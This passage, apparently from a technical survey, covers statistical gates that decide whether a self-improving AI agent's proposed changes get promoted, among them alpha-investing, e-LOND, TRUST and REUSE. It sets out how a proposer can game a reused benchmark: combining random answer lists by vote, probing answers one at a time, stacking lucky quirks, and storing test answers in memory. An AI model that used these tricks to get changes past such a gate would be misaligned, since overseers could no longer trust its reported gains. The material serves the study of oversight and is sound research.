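The bound is too loose to predict when this happens. With 20 discordant tasks it allows about 52,000 promotions, although by the 229th test even 20 straight wins would not pass. With 512 observations, *C* is 2⁵¹², and the bound places no practical limit on a run of realistic length. Real improvements become unlikely to pass long before any absolute limit is reached, as in the simulations.

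This proof does not apply to normally distributed scores, because the ratio has no upper limit for them, but similar results hold for some schedules. Tian and Ramdas prove that the expected number of real effects found is finite whenever the levels fall as 1/*k*ᵖ for a fixed *p* > 1. The schedule δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)] falls almost exactly as 1/*k*². Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reaches the same conclusion for gates that try to keep out unsafe changes, and notes that it can fail for a slower schedule such as 1/(*k* ln² *k*).

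The escape makes little difference in runs of realistic length. Scrivens calculates that if the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change add up to 1 over a million proposals, the probabilities of accepting a safe one add up to at most about 87. This limit applies when the average scores for safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. On 500 tasks with 15% discordance, a true gain of 1.7 points produces that separation.

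All these limits assume that the evidence per candidate stays about the same. A gate that can keep adding fresh tasks avoids them, because the number of tasks needed to confirm a gain of a given size grows only with the logarithm of *k*. But gains must eventually shrink, since no agent can solve more than 100% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues show that confirming the smaller gains near this ceiling can require more and more evaluation. Going from the first test to the thousandth multiplies the required tasks by about 4.6, while shrinking the true gain from two points to half a point multiplies them by 16.

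## Alpha-investing: earning back the error budget

Under alpha-spending, late candidates have little chance of promotion because every test uses up part of the error budget and nothing restores it. Alpha-investing returns some of the budget after each promotion, so a run that keeps finding improvements can keep testing at useful significance levels. In exchange, the designer stops trying to avoid every false promotion and instead limits the share of promotions that are false.

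### Accepting a few false promotions

A false discovery rate of 5% allows about one false promotion in a run of 20 promotions and about five in a run of 100. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, consider this goal useful when no single result matters much and the aim is a good set of findings. A geneticist who screens thousands of genes for links to cancer can tolerate a few wrong entries, because a wrong entry does not affect the others.

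Promotions are less separate than genes on a list, since each candidate builds on the last incumbent. But a false promotion does not make later ones false, because the gate compares each new candidate with the current incumbent, faults included. The change in true performance over a run is therefore the sum of the true gains and losses of its promotions. If a share *f* of promotions is false, the run still ends ahead as long as

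*f* × (average loss from a false promotion) < (1 − *f*) × (average gain from a real one)

When 5% of promotions are false, the run makes progress unless the average false promotion loses more than 19 times what the average real one gains. When 30% are false, that multiple falls to 2.3.

Foster and Stine (2013), in *Risk Inflation of Sequential Tests Controlled by Alpha Investing*, discuss a similar chain of decisions, in which a program adds each variable to a statistical model as soon as it looks significant. They argue that what matters is how well the model fits. By the same reasoning, the owner of a self-improving agent should care more about its final performance than about whether every step was an improvement.

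A family-wise limit still makes sense if one bad promotion could do more damage than many good ones could repair. The false discovery rate is also an average over possible runs, so the share of false promotions in a single short run can differ widely from it. A rate of 5% could mean that one promotion in 20 is false in every run, or that every promotion is false in one run out of 20 and none are false in the others.

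### Foster and Stine's rule

*Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) proposed the original method. The gate tracks its alpha-wealth, a budget for errors that is separate from the gambler's wealth that measures evidence for one candidate. A failed test at level *a* reduces alpha-wealth by *a*/(1 − *a*), while a promotion adds a fixed amount with no deduction. The gate may choose any level whose possible deduction does not exceed its current alpha-wealth.

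For a 5% error limit, the usual starting wealth is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the largest allowed payout is 0.05. Suppose the gate risks a tenth of its wealth on each test. The last column gives the power of a sign test on 500 tasks for a true gain of four points, with 15% of tasks discordant:

| Point in the run | Alpha-wealth | Level of the next test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0475 | 0.0047 | 39% |
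| After 20 failures | 0.0058 | 0.0006 | 17% |
| After 20 failures and one success | 0.056 | 0.0055 | 41% |
| After 100 failures | 0.0000013 | 0.00000013 | 0.2% |

One success after 20 failures leaves the gate with slightly more error budget than it had at the start. Under the alpha-spending schedule δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)], the next test would have a level of 0.0001 regardless of how many promotions the gate had made.

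The cost *a*/(1 − *a*) makes a test of a worthless candidate a fair trade. Let *R* be the number of promotions so far, *V* the number of false ones and *W* the alpha-wealth. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, follow the quantity

A = 0.05*R* − *V* + 0.0475 − *W*

which starts at zero. If a worthless candidate passes, 0.05*R* and *W* both rise by 0.05 and *V* rises by 1, so *A* falls by 1. If it fails, *W* falls by *a*/(1 − *a*), so *A* rises by that amount. The candidate passes with probability *a* at most, so the average change is at least −*a* + (1 − *a*) × *a*/(1 − *a*), which is zero. A real improvement never lowers *A*, whether it passes or fails. On average, *A* therefore never drops below zero. Since *W* cannot be negative either, the expected values satisfy

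E[V] / (E[R] + 0.95) ≤ 0.05

The left side is the marginal false discovery rate, or mFDR. It divides the average number of false promotions by the average number of promotions plus a constant. The ordinary false discovery rate is the average, across runs, of the share of promotions that are false. Foster and Stine acknowledge that mFDR is the weaker criterion. Suppose half of all runs make 19 good promotions and the other half make a single false one. With a constant of 0.95, the mFDR is 0.5/(10 + 0.95), or 4.6%, but the false discovery rate is 50%. The owner of one agent gets only one run, so the ordinary rate is more informative.

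### When the wealth runs out

At the starting wealth in the example, a failed test reduces wealth by 0.00475 and a successful one adds 0.05, so wealth holds steady only if about one test in 12 succeeds. If only 2% of proposals are real improvements, too few tests will succeed and wealth will fall. Stakes shrink along with wealth, so it never reaches zero, but the test levels soon become too strict for any proposal to pass. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) call this alpha-death in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*.

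The gate in the table would usually reach that state soon after its first success. If every real improvement gains four points, the chance that another promotion ever follows is about one in five when 2% of proposals are real improvements, and more than 80% when 20% are. Alpha-investing therefore helps a good proposer continue but does little for a weak one. In a long run of failures it can even be worse than alpha-spending, because a tenth of the remaining wealth shrinks faster than 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. If every test fails, its level is lower than alpha-spending's from the 55th test on.

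The opposite problem occurs after many successes. Twenty straight promotions would raise the wealth to 1.05 and the next level to 9.5%, so the gate would be easier to pass just when the easy improvements might be running out. Ramdas and colleagues use "piggybacking" to mean a series of bad decisions made possible by earlier successes.

### What later versions changed

Aharoni and Rosset let the designer separately choose a test's level, the amount it deducts from the error budget, and the reward that a pass adds back. For a given deduction, a lower level allows a larger reward. Suppose a test deducts 0.005 whether or not the candidate passes, and even the best candidate would pass only 40% of the time. Foster and Stine's rule corresponds to a level of 0.00498 and a reward of 0.055. Lowering the level to 0.00494 allows a reward of 0.0625 with almost no loss of power. Setting the reward to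 zero gives ordinary alpha-spending.

Javanmard and Montanari were the first to control the ordinary false discovery rate in a stream of tests. Their two methods, LOND and LORD, both start from a fixed schedule of levels β₁, β₂, … that add up to the allowed rate. LOND multiplies each scheduled level by one more than the number of promotions so far. LORD returns to the start of the schedule after every promotion. If the schedule is 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)] and the only promotion so far was at test 20, the level at test 21 is 0.0002 under LOND and 0.025 under LORD.

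LOND's multiplier works because each false promotion is a smaller share of the total when there are more promotions. If the gate has already made *D* promotions, a false one at test *k* adds at most 1/(*D* + 1) to the false share and happens with probability at most β_k(*D* + 1). Test *k* therefore adds at most β_k on average, and the β_k add up to the allowed rate.

Ramdas and colleagues addressed both alpha-death and piggybacking by giving old decisions less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a promotion made 100 tests ago counts 37% as much as a new one. A gate that has run out of alpha-wealth can pause promotions and resume once its earlier decisions carry less weight. Discounting suits a company that cares about its recent experiments. It is harder to justify for a self-improving agent, because a bad change from 100 tests ago is still in the code.

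SAFFRON, a method from 2018, deducts from the error budget only when a test's p-value is above a cutoff, such as 0.5, and halves its test levels to compensate. Real improvements seldom have such high p-values, so testing them uses almost none of the budget, and the method gains most when many proposals are good. ADDIS, the source of the ADDIS-Spending method described earlier, also saves budget on clearly harmful candidates.

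### When the proposer learns from results

These methods differ in how much dependence between tests they allow. LOND's argument requires that a worthless candidate pass with probability at most β_k(*D* + 1), given the number of promotions so far. This can fail when two similar candidates benefit from the same lucky tasks. After the gate promotes one, the other is also likely to look good, and the promotion has just raised the gate's level. According to Ramdas and colleagues' summary, most of the earlier methods needed independent p-values or p-values that stay valid given past decisions. LOND allowed any dependence only after a correction that lowered its levels.

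A version of LOND called e-LOND avoids this problem by using e-values. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) credits Xu and Ramdas with starting this line of work in 2024. The gate promotes a candidate only if its e-value *E* is at least 1/[β_k(*D* + 1)]. A false promotion then adds at most 1/(*D* + 1) to the false share, which is at most β_k*E*, a bound that does not include the number of promotions. Because β_k is fixed in advance and *E* averages at most 1 for a worthless candidate, the argument works however the tests depend on one another.

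The related e-LORD method, published in 2025, allows the gate to adjust how much of the remaining budget it uses as testing proceeds, but it requires each e-value to average at most 1 given everything that happened before. A proposer can learn from earlier results without breaking this condition, as long as the gate tests each new candidate on fresh tasks. If the gate reuses tasks that shaped the candidate, the e-value itself may be invalid, and neither e-LOND nor e-LORD corrects for that.

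More recent work aims to waste less evidence. If a candidate needs an e-value of 20 and reaches 25.6, *SCORE* (2026) proposes a refund for the excess.

### Stopping early within a stream of tests

So far the gate has finished each evaluation before setting the level for the next. In the doubly sequential setting that Yao and colleagues study, several evaluations can run at once and each can stop at any time. Most methods for this setting fix a test's level when the test begins. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026), for example, takes a version of e-LOND designed for overlapping tests and adapts it to experiments that new treatments can join at any time.

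Yao and colleagues, who use always-valid p-values, instead let the significance levels change while tests are running. Selecting either version in a test earns back alpha-wealth, which the method can immediately give to tests still running. A candidate with promising but insufficient evidence might therefore pass because another test succeeded.

The method is an awkward fit for a self-improvement loop. Each promotion replaces the incumbent that the other candidates were being tested against, so the gate may need to restart their tests. The method also limits a different error rate, the expected share of selections that pick the worse version, and keeping the incumbent can count as a selection. Suppose the gate correctly keeps the incumbent in 90 tests and promotes ten candidates, five of them harmful. Then only 5% of its selections are wrong, even though half of its promotions are harmful.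 The main form of the method also assumes that one of the two versions is always better, so its error rate doesn't account for changes that have no effect.

### TRUST

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, apply e-LORD to agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflow. Their gate, TRUST, runs a noninferiority test, so a promotion counts as an error only if the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least the margin. TRUST limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of promotions that are errors. In their main experiments, the margin is 10 percentage points and the limit is 30%. The guarantee therefore allows up to 30% of promotions, on average, to be at least 10 points worse than the incumbent, and it does not count a promotion that is nine points worse as an error.

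Before each test, TRUST sets the level to

α_t = ρ_t × B_t × (R + 1)

up to a fixed maximum. Here B_t is the remaining budget, ρ_t is the fraction of it to spend and *R* is the number of promotions so far. The test then uses up α_t/(*R* + 1) of the budget. By default, TRUST divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds. With a 30% budget and 30 rounds, each test uses 0.01, so the level is 0.01 before the first promotion, 0.02 after one and 0.05 after four. The required e-value falls from 100 to 50 and then to 20. The budget never grows, but each promotion makes what remains of it go further.

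The proof follows the argument for LOND. A false promotion happens with probability at most α_t and adds at most 1/(*R* + 1) to the false share, so on average each test adds no more to that share than it uses from the budget. The limit still holds if the designer stops the run early because of its results.

TRUST tests promising edits at a higher significance level. A language model reads the proposed edit and the feedback from earlier rounds, scores the edit on safety, generality and other criteria, and adjusts the fraction ρ_t accordingly. TRUST fixes the level before the new results arrive and cannot exceed the error budget, so bad judgement by the language model can reduce power but cannot break the guarantee.

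In one run on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the starting prompt told the agent to answer with the first article title it saw. An early edit told the agent to split up complicated questions but left the bad instruction in place. The language model recommended a very strict significance level, and TRUST rejected the edit. A copy of TRUST without the language model accepted it on identical results. The edit was a real improvement, but TRUST later found a larger one and finished with a score of 47.2%, compared with 44.0% for the copy. Over five runs, TRUST averaged 44.9% and the copy 43.8%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either average.

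**Correcting for reused tasks.** TRUST has a pool of 200 evaluation tasks. Each round draws up to 40 of them at random, then returns them. After five rounds it has used about two thirds of the pool, and after ten about 89%. The proposer sees feedback from earlier rounds, so a candidate may do better on used tasks than on new ones. TRUST corrects for this by requiring stronger results in proportion to the chance that the next task has been used before. At the main setting, if every task has been used, the correction moves the boundary of the null hypothesis from a loss of 10 points to a loss of 8.

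The guarantee depends on the assumption that this allowance is large enough, meaning that a candidate whose true loss is at least 10 points must appear to lose at least eight, on average, on used tasks. Gao and colleagues do not test this assumption and say they cannot determine the right correction from data.

Some of the allowed edits could violate it. One type of edit stores up to three past tasks in the agent's memory, and one example entry includes the correct answer. In the second round, only 40 tasks have been used. If the agent previously failed the three stored tasks and now solves them, its average on used tasks rises by 7.5 points, well beyond the two-point allowance. Late in the run, when nearly 200 tasks have been used, the same three would add only about 1.5 points.

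A separate stress test shows how large the effect can get without a correction. The agent used keep-if-better, with the same 20 tasks for proposing and evaluating changes. Its score on those tasks rose by 24.4 points, but by the tenth round its score on 100 test tasks had fallen 2.2 points below the start. In one case, the agent stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album along with the answer. The agent then got that question right, but the entry also came up for other questions containing the word "album" and changed which articles the agent read. Promoting this change lowered the test score from 54.6% to 48.0%, with 13 tasks getting worse and none better. The setting was much harsher than TRUST's main experiments, so the result does not show how large the correction should be there.

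### Results on three benchmarks

Gao and colleagues compared gates on HotpotQA, the reading test DROP and the programming benchmark APPS, using two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They planted weaknesses in the starting agent so there would be clear improvements to find. In each of 30 rounds, the proposer wrote three edits, and the one that did best on 20 tasks from the previous round went to the gate. They ran each gate five times per setting. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on 300 test tasks that no gate used. A promotion counts as false here if the test score did not rise, which is much stricter than TRUST's own definition of an error.

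| Benchmark and model | Keep-if-better: gain | False | PACE: gain | False | TRUST: gain | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 65% | 10.2 | 0% | 11.6 | 10% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 45% | 26.4 | 7% | 27.7 | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 35% | 29.7 | 0% | 31.5 | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 37% | 13.2 | 0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 41% | 28.7 | 0% | 34.6 | 0% |
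| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 50% | 26.2 | 0% | 26.5 | 7% |
| Average | 23.6 | 46% | 22.4 | 1% | 24.8 | 3% |

TRUST made far fewer false promotions than its guarantee allowed. The reported standard errors imply that only two of its 30 runs contained any, and that these made up half the promotions in one run and a third in the other. Its largest average fall from an earlier peak in any setting was 0.3 points, compared with 8.5 for keep-if-better.

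For example, in a run on APPS, keep-if-better mistakenly kept an edit that added an instruction to finish once the agent's program would pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 evaluation tasks, four scores rose and two fell, for an average gain of four points, but the score on the test tasks fell from 75% to 67%. One program written after the edit gave the right answer to the first example and the wrong answer to the second.

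TRUST's gains over PACE are less certain. Its average was higher in all six settings, which would happen by chance about one time in 64 if the two gates were equally good and the settings were independent. But most of the differences were small compared with the variation across five runs. Both gates also missed most improvements. TRUST promoted about 14% of the candidates that raised the test score and PACE about 8%, compared with about 51% for keep-if-better.

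Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine with a family-wise error budget of 50%. One never promoted anything, and the other made three promotions in 30 runs. Other family-wise gates might do better, because the version that made three promotions used a Hoeffding bound, which on 40 tasks requires a measured gain of about 32 points even at the first and most lenient test.

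### Can such a gate find real improvements?

ZayxShawn had earlier concluded that a self-improving agent is better off without error control across rounds. The PACE experiments included a gate that controlled the false discovery rate with decaying memory. With the error limit set to 1%, this gate gained none of the planted improvement of about 57 points. With only 20 evaluation tasks, it gained 41 points on average. PACE gained the full amount in both cases.

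The schedule of levels may explain the failure. Under the default schedule that Ramdas and colleagues suggest, a 1% limit gives the second test a level of about 0.00005, which requires an e-value of about 18,000. A 57-point gain on 40 tasks means about 23 wins, and betting half the current wealth each time turns 23 straight wins into an e-value of only about 11,000. ZayxShawn does not report the schedule or say whether that gate used the same bet, so the cause could be something else.

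TRUST's results show that a gate can control errors over a whole run and still find planted improvements, but much of its power comes from the noninferiority margin. With a 10-point margin, a tie on a task counts as evidence for the candidate, because a candidate that was 10 points worse would lose more often. On 40 fresh tasks scored as right or wrong, TRUST's first test at the default level passes a candidate with five wins, no losses and 35 ties. Without a loss, PACE needs eight wins, and TRUST would need 11 if it had no margin.

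Gao and colleagues varied the margin on HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model:

| Margin | Gain | False promotions | Improvements promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.0 | none made | 0% |
| 5 points | 4.9 | 0% | 2% |
| 10 points | 11.6 | 10% | 18% |
| 15 points | 11.6 | 58% | 66% |

Without a margin, TRUST promoted nothing, while PACE, which also has no margin, gained 10.2 points in the same setting. This agrees with ZayxShawn's finding. TRUST's default level reaches PACE's 5% only after four promotions in a run, so TRUST is stricter when most of the gain comes from the first few changes.

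At a margin of 15 points, TRUST made almost as many false promotions as keep-if-better. Ties alone can explain much of this. A candidate that gave the same answers as the incumbent on 40 fresh tasks would reach an e-value of about 45, which by default is enough to pass once two promotions have been made. With a 10-point margin it would reach 9.5, which is enough only after ten promotions. These promotions would not violate the guarantee, since a candidate identical to the incumbent is not 10 or 15 points worse.

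## Using one benchmark for every decision

TRUST assumes a limit on how much earlier results on its tasks can inflate a candidate's score. The other guarantees described so far make the stronger assumption that the tasks used to judge a candidate had no influence on it. A loop that uses one benchmark for every decision can violate this assumption from the second round on.

For any set of 100 tasks, some worthless prompts will happen to score well, and a proposer that learns from results can search for them. The candidate then depends on the evaluation set, so a worthless one can pass a 5% test with probability up to 100%. An e-process fails too, because its bets are no longer fair once the proposer has learned some of the answers.

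Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an analysis as a series of steps, each of which would be valid if the earlier results were fixed. In practice the earlier results come from the same data, so the guarantee for each step no longer holds. Its classic example is Freedman's paradox (1983), in which an analyst picks the variables that look significant in a dataset and fits a model to the same data. The model shows significant relationships even when none exist.

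### Learning the answers from scores

A proposer can fit a candidate to the tasks without seeing any of them. Suppose the evaluation set has 100 true-or-false questions that the agent can only guess at, so the incumbent gets 50 right. The proposer writes 100 candidate prompts, each with a random list of 100 answers, and the gate reports each prompt's score. The proposer discards lists that scored exactly 50 and reverses every answer in those that scored below 50. The remaining lists typically have about 54 correct answers.

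The proposer then takes a majority vote of the lists on each question. Each vote is slightly better than a coin flip, but there are more than 90 of them, and the combined list gets about 80 questions right. It is right on about 40 questions that the incumbent gets wrong, and wrong on about ten that the incumbent gets right, which gives a p-value of 0.00001. This would pass even if the gate had divided a 5% error budget among 1,000 tests. On new questions, the prompt would do no better than guessing.

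This is a variant of an attack on machine-learning competitions that *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, ranks entries on a public leaderboard using part of the test data and decides the final ranking on the rest. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 4,000 public and 8,000 private answers. Making random submissions and then combining them by vote produced a score well above chance on the public part, while accuracy on the private part stayed near 50%. The false advantage is proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of public answers.

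A language model would not normally do this on purpose, but a proposer that keeps building on changes that scored well combines small lucky gains in a similar way.

### Fresh tasks, noisy answers and coarse answers

The simplest remedy is to draw new tasks for every decision, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does for its confirmations. The earlier guarantees then apply, but the number of tasks needed grows with the number of decisions. Dividing 10,000 tasks among 200 rounds leaves 50 for each, of which seven or eight would be discordant at the 15% rate used earlier. With eight discordant tasks, a candidate would have to win seven to pass even a 5% test, a lead of 12 percentage points. The proposer can study the used tasks afterwards as development tasks.

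Another approach is to keep one evaluation set and limit what the proposer can learn from it. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm compares a candidate's score on development tasks with its score on the evaluation set. Suppose the candidate solves 70% of the development tasks and the threshold is one point. If the evaluation score is within about a point of 70%, the algorithm returns 70%, which the proposer already has. If the evaluation score is 62%, it returns 62% plus random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

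The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The two kinds of noise together make the replies differentially private, meaning that changing any single evaluation task would hardly change the probability of any reply. A proposer that sees only these replies learns little about individual tasks, so it cannot fit a candidate to them. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it grows much faster with the number of times the proposer overfits.

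The guarantee covers every possible proposer, including one that is trying to cheat, so it requires a very large set of evaluation tasks. Suppose a designer wants 1,000 answers that are all within five points of the truth with 95% probability, and allows for ten cases of overfitting. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, the designer needs about 69 million tasks. A much smaller set might work well in practice, but the theorem would not cover it.

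Blum and Hardt make the replies coarse instead of noisy. Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the best score so far by a set margin, and rounds the score it reports. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of five points, the best score can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, so relatively few sequences of replies are possible. This limits how closely a candidate can depend on the evaluation set.

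In the simulated attack, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin showed only a small bias. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so random submissions produced few records for the attacker to combine by vote. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating contest, the Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, so it did little to distort an honest competition.

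The formal guarantee is again loose. For 1,600 submissions and 10,000 tasks, the best choice of margin still allows an error of about 16 points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports that entrants can severely overfit the Ladder's leaderboard when the sample is small. The Ladder protects the accuracy of the best reported score, but it does not test each promotion. The self-adjusting version uses a margin of one standard error, so a worthless candidate that has learned nothing from the tasks would pass about 16% of the time.

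### Returning only the decision

Even if a gate hides the scores and tells the proposer only whether it promoted the candidate, the proposer can still recover the benchmark's answers if the gate uses keep-if-better. In the true-or-false example, the proposer can change one answer at a time. A promotion shows that the new answer is right, and a rejection shows that the old one was, so after 100 rounds the proposer has all 100 correct answers.

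A strict sign test would stop this attack, because a change to one answer produces only one discordant task and a p-value of 0.5 at best. But the proposer still learns something from each decision, and the gate has to account for that. Dwork and colleagues show how to do this by counting the possible sequences of answers. If an evaluation set is used to answer *m* yes-or-no questions, and at most *B* of the answers are yes, there are at most about *m*ᴮ possible sequences. The chance of an error on any one question is then at most about *m*ᴮ times the chance on fresh data.

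REUSE, the gate that Sun and colleagues propose, applies this idea to self-improvement. It makes two assumptions:

1. The evaluation tasks are a random sample from the tasks that matter, drawn independently of the starting system, the development data and the proposer's own randomness.
2. The evaluation tasks can influence later candidates only through the gate's past decisions.

The proposer may otherwise do anything, including studying its failures on development tasks. However, the assumptions are easy to break by accident. A language model violates the first if its training data included the benchmark, and an agent violates the second if it takes notes while attempting the evaluation tasks and keeps them for later rounds.

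In principle, we could list, before looking at any evaluation results, what the proposer would submit after every possible sequence of decisions. The list would form an enormous tree of candidates and incumbents. The evaluation results determine which branch the run follows, but they cannot change the candidates on any branch. Every comparison in the tree is therefore between two versions fixed in advance, so an ordinary sign test is valid for it. If the gate divides its error budget among all the comparisons in the tree, the budget also covers the ones the run makes.

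### How REUSE divides the budget

Suppose each round has *K* candidates, and the gate has made *p* promotions before round *t*. Those promotions could have happened in any *p* of the previous *t* − 1 rounds, and each could have gone to any of the *K* candidates. The number of possible histories is therefore

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

With two candidates per round, for example, there are four possible histories before round 3 if the gate has made one promotion. It came in round 1 or 2 and went to the first or second candidate. Each history leads to *K* new comparisons, and REUSE gives each of them the error allowance

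δ_{t,p} = α w_t v_p / [C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ⁺¹]

Here α is the error budget for the whole run. The weights w_t = 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] divide it among rounds, as in the alpha-spending schedule described earlier. The weights v_p = 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] then divide each round's share among the possible numbers of earlier promotions. Each set of weights adds up to at most 1.

The chance of an error anywhere in the tree is at most the sum of all the allowances, a step known as a union bound. For each *t* and *p*, the number of comparisons cancels the denominator, which leaves

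Σ_t Σ_p C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ × K × δ_{t,p} = α Σ_t w_t Σ_p v_p ≤ α

With α = 0.05, there is therefore at least a 95% probability that every promotion in the run is a real improvement, even though the gate used the same tasks for every decision.

REUSE applies half of each allowance to the sign test. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The other half goes to a lower confidence bound on that candidate's gain. The sum of these bounds, with negative bounds counted as zero, is a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement. The gate does not reveal this figure to the proposer during the run.

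### What the guarantee costs

Take round 200 of a run with eight candidates per round and three earlier promotions. The three promotions could have fallen in about 1.3 million combinations of rounds, and they could have gone to any of 8³ = 512 combinations of candidates. That makes about 660 million histories and 5.3 billion possible comparisons. The allowance is

δ = 0.05 × (1/40,200) × (1/20) / (1,293,699 × 8⁴) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷

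Such a tiny level increases the required gain only moderately, because the gain depends on the level's logarithm. Sun and colleagues' formula gives the smallest detectable gain as √(2*dL*/*n*), where *d* is the share of discordant tasks, *n* is the number of tasks, and *L* = ln(2/δ), which is about 39.7 here. If 10% of tasks are discordant, that gain is about 6.3 points on 2,000 tasks and 2.8 points on 10,000.

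A Bonferroni correction for 1,600 comparisons would give each test a significance level of about 0.00003. By the same formula, the smallest detectable gain on 2,000 tasks would then be 3.2 points, so accounting for reuse roughly doubles it at this stage of the run. Offsetting that increase would take nearly four times as many tasks, whereas using fresh tasks in every round would take 200 times as many.

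Each promotion shrinks the allowance and raises the smallest gain that the benchmark can detect. One more promotion before round 200 would make the allowance almost 600 times smaller. After 13 promotions, the smallest detectable gain on 2,000 tasks would be about 9.7 points.

Some increase of this kind is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that sees only the gate's decisions and still defeats a broad class of gates if their thresholds rise too slowly. The proposer attaches a random quirk, which has no effect on true performance, to each real improvement. It sets the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to raise its score on the evaluation tasks. After enough promotions, the proposer combines the successful quirks into one candidate that scores very well but has no true gain. REUSE's thresholds rise at about the minimum rate needed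 to stop this. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not rule out a gate with more slowly rising thresholds for tasks that an agent either passes or fails.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset that describes patches of forest by features such as elevation and soil type. The task was to predict whether each patch had one particular type of tree cover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed changes to a conventional classifier's settings, at most two at a time. The language model itself never changed, and ordinary classification of tabular data is much simpler than the work of a coding agent.

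The proposer had a separate development set of 20,000 examples, and 50,000 audit examples measured the true gains. Each gate had 30 runs of 200 rounds with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples, and 30 more with 10,000. Except under REUSE, the proposer also saw the scores on the evaluation set. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the starting classifier, and the last column is the amount by which the evaluation set overstated the final gain:

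| Examples | Gate | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Keep-if-better | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | Keep-if-better | 14.2 | 71 of 426 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
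| 10,000 | 5% test for each candidate | 8.1 | 3 of 243 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | Bonferroni | 6.5 | 0 of 194 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | REUSE | 5.9 | 0 of 177 | 7.2 | 0.1 |

REUSE made no false promotions and finished level with keep-if-better. Keep-if-better's false promotions did little lasting harm, since the worst lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The Bonferroni gate also made no false promotions, although its guarantee does not cover reused tasks and its proposer saw the scores. The experiment therefore shows that strict tests prevent false promotions, but not that a gate needs REUSE's extra correction.

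The clearest difference is between REUSE and the Bonferroni gate on 2,000 examples. One reason is that REUSE gives much more of its budget to early tests. If it tests one candidate at a time (*K* = 1), its first sign test has a level of 0.00625, 200 times the Bonferroni gate's 0.00003.

A larger early budget cannot be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round. It had the same large budget for its first test, but on 2,000 examples it made only 1.0 promotions per run, fewer than the Bonferroni gate's 1.3. In the main experiment, the proposer could build up a draft on the development set, and the draft had to look clearly better there before the gate tested it. In ten further runs with the same settings, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times in 200 rounds.

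Drafting can combine several small improvements into one large enough to detect. It also keeps the error allowance from shrinking, because *t* counts only the rounds in which the gate uses the evaluation set. On the fourth such test, after three promotions and with one candidate at a time, the smallest detectable gain is 3.1 points instead of 6.3. The Bonferroni gate had no drafting stage and tested every small edit separately, so the comparison is partly between two ways of searching. With the same drafts, a Bonferroni gate might have done just as well.

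The development set was also large enough to filter out most bad changes. In another ten runs, with 10,000 evaluation examples, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 and let through any draft that looked even slightly better. REUSE then rejected all nine worthless or harmful candidates it received and made 47 promotions, none false. Without the final test, the same procedure made six false promotions, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.6 points. The two versions' final gains did not differ significantly.

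With 2,000 examples, the guaranteed minimum gain averaged 0.9 points, far below the true gain of 7.0, because each promotion subtracts its own margin of error. Comparing the final version directly with the original subtracts only one margin, and this guaranteed an average of 3.1 points. With 10,000 examples, the two guarantees averaged 2.7 and 5.3 points.

### How much reuse overfits in practice

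Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, and the results have often held up better than the theory of adaptive data analysis suggests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. Overfitting to the old test images should have produced the opposite pattern, with the newest models losing the most because their designers had the most results to learn from. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

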